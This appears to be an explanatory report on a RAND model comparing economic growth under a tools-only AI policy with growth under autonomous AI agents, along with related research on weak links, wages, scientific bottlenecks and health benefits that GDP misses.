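Agent World adds N agents, each of which does the work of ω people:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

If total labour doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by 57%. Sytsma varies ω from 1 to 10, where 10 represents an agent that works day and night and is also about twice as productive as a person.

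In this model, research raises productivity, A. The yearly increase in A is λ × R × A^0.45, where R is research effort and λ is a constant set so that productivity grows 0.9% in 2025. Ideas get harder to find as A rises, so when A doubles, the same research effort produces a growth rate about a third lower.

In Tool World, S human scientists with AI assistants count as (1 + t) × S scientists, where t is between 0.1 and 0.9. In Agent World, M agents also do research by themselves, so the total is equivalent to S + aM scientists, where a is between 1 and 20.

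The number of agents depends on how much hardware the economy has. The economy invests between 0.3% and 10% of GDP in computing each year, and the price of hardware falls by 15% a year. A "takeoff" occurs at some point between 2026 and 2030, after which each unit of hardware supports more agents as hardware prices fall. By 2045, a dollar buys 26 times as much hardware as in 2025. Under the most favourable assumption, each unit of hardware also supports 26 times as many agents, so a dollar buys more than 600 times as many agents, compared with about 36 times as many under the least favourable assumption.

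### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain values at random. Without AI, the economy grew by 1.8% a year.

| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median yearly growth | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average GDP in 2045 (economy without AI = 1) | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045 it was on average 3.55 times as large, which Sytsma rounds to 3.6. Elsewhere the text gives this ratio as "three times" and "nearly four times".

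A few explosive runs raise the average ratio to 3.6, even though 3.8 extra points of growth a year for 20 years would make an economy only about 2.1 times larger. Suppose Agent World grows at the median rate of 4.6% in nine runs out of ten and at 19% in the tenth. Its economy ends up about 1.65 times the size of Tool World's in each of the nine runs and about 22 times the size in the tenth. The average gap in growth is then 4.0 points and the average ratio is 3.7, both close to RAND's results. The ratio in a typical run is therefore much nearer to 1.65 than to 3.6.

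Growth was explosive mostly in runs where agents took over research. Where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World. Where they made up at least 90%, annual growth was more than 30 percentage points higher by 2045, though elsewhere in the study the figure is 15 or 25. Much of the average loss from choosing tools therefore comes from scenarios where AI does nearly all research, and these are also the scenarios that most worry supporters of restraint.

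In about 2% of runs, Tool World came out ahead, by an average of 0.1 points a year. Sytsma attributes this to agents that were scarce and not very efficient. The research equations may also contribute, because a scientist with an AI assistant counts as up to 1.9 scientists in Tool World but as only one in Agent World. In reality, people would keep using their tools after agents arrived, so these runs are weak evidence that tools can outperform agents.

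### Assumptions behind the gap

Tool World's economy grows slowly mainly because Sytsma defines it so that its workforce can grow only as fast as the human population, by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% later. He acknowledges that this makes Agent World's lead unsurprising.

The equations also leave out much of what tools do. In Tool World, AI affects output only through research, so a program that helps an accountant finish twice as many tax returns adds nothing to output directly. The value of t is constant in each run, so AI assistants are no better in 2045 than in 2025. If better tools in ordinary jobs made Tool World 30% richer by 2045, the average ratio would fall from 3.55 to about 2.7.

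Real steering proposals would also allow more automation than Tool World does. Aguirre's rules would permit driverless taxis under suitable safeguards, because they are autonomous but narrow. Tool World has no driverless taxis, because it never allows AI to replace a worker completely. Aguirre's policy should therefore give up less growth than RAND estimates, though the model can't measure how much less.

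Agent World's fast growth depends on agents and people being interchangeable. Suppose instead that each unit of output needs one hour of work that AI can do and one hour that only people can do. A hundred people who work for an hour each produce 50 units. Adding 1,000 agents raises this to 100, because people can then spend the whole hour on the work that agents can't do. Further agents add nothing. If the agents could do both kinds of work, the same 1,000 would raise output to 550.

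Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that such tasks will restrain growth from AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that their paper suggests output will be about 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become noticeable some time after 2100. That is close to RAND's result for Tool World, so if Jones and Tonetti are right, barring agents would give up little growth for at least the next decade. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow and predicts at least 30%.

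The economist Tom Cunningham thinks this disagreement is mainly about when fully capable AI will arrive. His draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* defines AGI as AI that can do every task a human can, including physical work through a robot, so AGI has not arrived if people still have to do some essential task. Cunningham also cites a survey in which experts expected rapid AI progress to add about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth between 2025 and 2050. He finds this forecast hard to reconcile with the survey's definition of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

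Weak links may delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating nearly all the weak links, whereas an AI that is superhuman only at programming could help somebody hack the financial system. This strengthens the case for restraint in the near term, when it may sacrifice little growth and the risk is already significant.

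RAND's model leaves out such dangers because it assumes that researchers have solved alignment. It therefore estimates how much growth a tools-only policy would give up if agents turned out to be safe. The model also leaves out unemployment, political opposition and other problems with moving to an economy run by agents. It sets no explicit limit on energy, although some of its runs have thousands of times more agents than people.

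The model's results depend most on how many agents a unit of hardware can support, which is also one of its least certain inputs. Sytsma varies this number by a factor of a thousand because there is no direct evidence for any value. The share of GDP invested in computing has the next largest effect. His results are therefore stronger evidence that agents could add a great deal to growth than for the specific estimate of 3.8 points.

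### How much safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also calculates how valuable Tool World's unmeasured benefits, such as safety, would have to be to make up for the lost growth. He adds up each run's output to 2045, discounted at 8% a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts for 21 cents. For each world, he then finds the guaranteed total that a planner would consider as good as the uncertain results. A cautious planner gives less weight to the explosive runs and so values Agent World less.

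Tool World's total discounted output would have to rise by 23% to match Agent World's for a planner who hardly minds risk, and by 10% for a very cautious one. That output is worth about 12 times current yearly GDP, so the increases equal 2.8 and 1.2 years of GDP. In the United States, the lower figure is about $32 trillion.

Most of the extra growth comes late and the calculation stops in 2045, so the cost looks modest for an economy that ends up 3.6 times larger. When Sytsma extends the growth difference past that date, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times yearly GDP.

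He considers the original threshold low compared with the value of preventing human extinction. His formula can be used to test this. For the planner who hardly minds risk, an added 10% chance of losing all output would cancel Agent World's advantage. For the more cautious planners, losing all output is infinitely bad under the formula, so any added chance of it would outweigh the growth. That result is too extreme to guide policy, but the 10% figure leaves out the value of the lives lost and of everything after 2045.

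Sytsma's estimate of the value of speeding up Agent World needs more caution. In the median run, bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. But his method moves the whole path of output forward, including growth that has nothing to do with agents. It would still give about 20% of a year's GDP, roughly a third of the estimate, for an economy that grows by a steady 2% a year with no takeoff.

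### Whether most of the value lies in research

Many supporters of a tools-only path hope to keep the greatest benefits of AI by using it for science. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of Mechanize's founders, argued in a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that most of the economic value lies elsewhere. They start with past growth in the United States, where output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that public research added roughly as much. Research therefore explains only about a fifth of the growth, while about half came from giving workers more capital.

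They estimate that 10% more labour throughout the economy raises output by about 6%, while 10% more research raises it by a little over 1%. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company that wants to earn money from automation will therefore mostly automate ordinary jobs.

Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that, of 14 tasks medical scientists do, AI could do only six by reasoning alone. These six include writing articles and grant applications, but only one of the five most important tasks. The other eight include preparing tissue samples, operating microscopes and directing studies. They expect that by the time AI can do all of a scientist's job, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

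Critics reply that companies may automate AI research unusually early because AI researchers are expensive, AI companies know the work well, and one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Automating research on AI, chips or weapons could also give a country more power than automating shops and offices, even if it added less to GDP. Critics also say the essay concentrates on jobs that AI takes over completely and neglects people who work with AI, as they would under a tools-only policy.

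The record since then partly supports both sides. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that Epoch found no model good enough to work as one of its employees, so AI did not master ordinary office work first. But mathematics depends on reasoning alone, and Erdil and Barnett had expected such tasks to be easier for AI. Laboratory science, which requires many other skills, is a better test of their argument.

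If they are right, a plan that allows AI for science but bars general agents would keep the smaller part of the economic gains. If AI tools doubled the contribution of research to American growth, growth would rise from 1.9% to 2.3% a year, and after 20 years people would be about 8% richer than they would otherwise be. Automation that doubled the effective workforce would raise output by about 50%, based on their estimate of the value of labour.

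Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that fully automated research but did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. A tools-only plan could not count on this gain, because full automation would require the agents it forbids. But the plan could also allow tools in ordinary jobs, such as an assistant for a nurse or an electrician, so its growth would not have to come from research alone.

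### What happens to wages

Workers don't necessarily earn more in a larger economy. In RAND's model, people and agents compete for the same work. If agents suddenly increased total labour tenfold while capital and technology stayed the same, output would more than quadruple but human wages would fall by about 55%. More capital and better technology would later push wages up again. Sytsma warns that inequality could become extreme if a few owners received most of the income from AI.

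*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) examines whether workers earn more when AI is uneven, with great strengths and weaknesses, or when it is good at everything. In the paper's model, each problem requires two kinds of knowledge, and people know more of one while AI knows more of the other. AI systems bring the problems they can't solve to a person, whose pay is proportional to the share of those problems the person can help with.

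The effect on pay depends on whether people and AI can combine partial answers. In medicine, for example, a doctor can contribute knowledge of the patient while the AI draws on the medical literature. In some other jobs, a person can help only by supplying a complete answer. The invented figures below show how the same kind of improvement can raise or lower pay.

| Change in the AI | Unsolved problems | Problems the person can help with | Share |
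|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| It improves at what it does best | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| It improves at its weaker subject, and partial answers combine | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| It improves at its weaker subject, and only complete answers help | 80 | 36 | 45% |

A person's pay rises when AI improves in its strong subject, because it stops asking them questions they couldn't have answered anyway. Improvement in its weaker subject lowers pay if partial answers can be combined, because AI then solves problems that used to require the person. If only complete answers help, improvement in the weaker subject can raise pay, and it always does once AI is far enough ahead of people in its strong subject.

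Ide and Talamàs conclude that workers earn the most with a deliberately uneven AI when partial answers can be combined and people are very strong in one subject. When only complete answers help and people are very weak in one subject, workers earn the most with general AI. The first result supports steering towards AI that lacks people's main strengths, but nobody has measured how often partial answers can be combined. In the model, all people are identical and their knowledge is fixed, so it can't show who would lose their job or who could retrain. Because its AI systems can work as independent producers, the model supports limits on generality much more than limits on agency.

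### When testing limits research

How much science would lose without agents depends on what is slowing it down. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of scientists with data on 15 million uses of Google's Gemini and a list of more than 2,600 specialised models. The scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. They used language models for analysis, programming and writing, and specialised models for predictions and simulations.

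Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards work such as experiments and data collection. 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its work. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and the answers are the scientists' own impressions.

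If testing is the bottleneck, agents add less to what tools can already do. Suppose a project takes six months of reading, planning and analysis, followed by 12 months of experiments. Tools that halve the first stage shorten the project from 18 months to 15. Agents that finish the first stage instantly shorten it only to 12. Agents would help much more if they could also run the experiments, but Hall quotes the Stanford scientist James Zou as saying that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

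The difference is far greater in fields without laboratories. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions to explore how much AI might speed up discovery. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and could rise to 15 or 16 times its present level if AI automated every step that isn't physical. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, but they suggest that limiting AI to tools would hold back computer science much more than medicine.

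Much of scientists' current use of AI doesn't require an autonomous agent. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. Unlike a ban on general models, a ban on unsupervised agents wouldn't affect this use. A government that chose the tools-only path could also pay for more laboratories and clinical trials to test more of the ideas the tools produce.

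### Health and other benefits that GDP misses

GDP measures what an economy produces and sells, so it can miss the benefits people care about most. Suppose a $1,000 pill cures a disease that used to cost $10,000 a year to treat. Patients are much better off, but spending on their treatment falls. GDP also leaves out the value of a longer life, except for what people produce and buy during the extra years.

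These omissions could be as large as the losses RAND estimates. If AI gave each of about 340 million Americans one more healthy year, and each person valued it at $100,000, the benefit would be worth $34 trillion. That is slightly more than the $32 trillion that RAND's most cautious planner would need to prefer Tool World.

The policy implication depends on which kind of AI could provide the extra year. If medical tools could provide it as soon as agents could, the extra year would be no reason to allow agents, and Tool World's 3% gain in GDP would greatly understate what tools are worth. If only agents could provide it, the loss from barring them would be about twice the cautious planner's figure. The survey of scientists gives some reason to expect that tools could provide it as soon as agents, since experiments and trials would slow down both kinds of AI.
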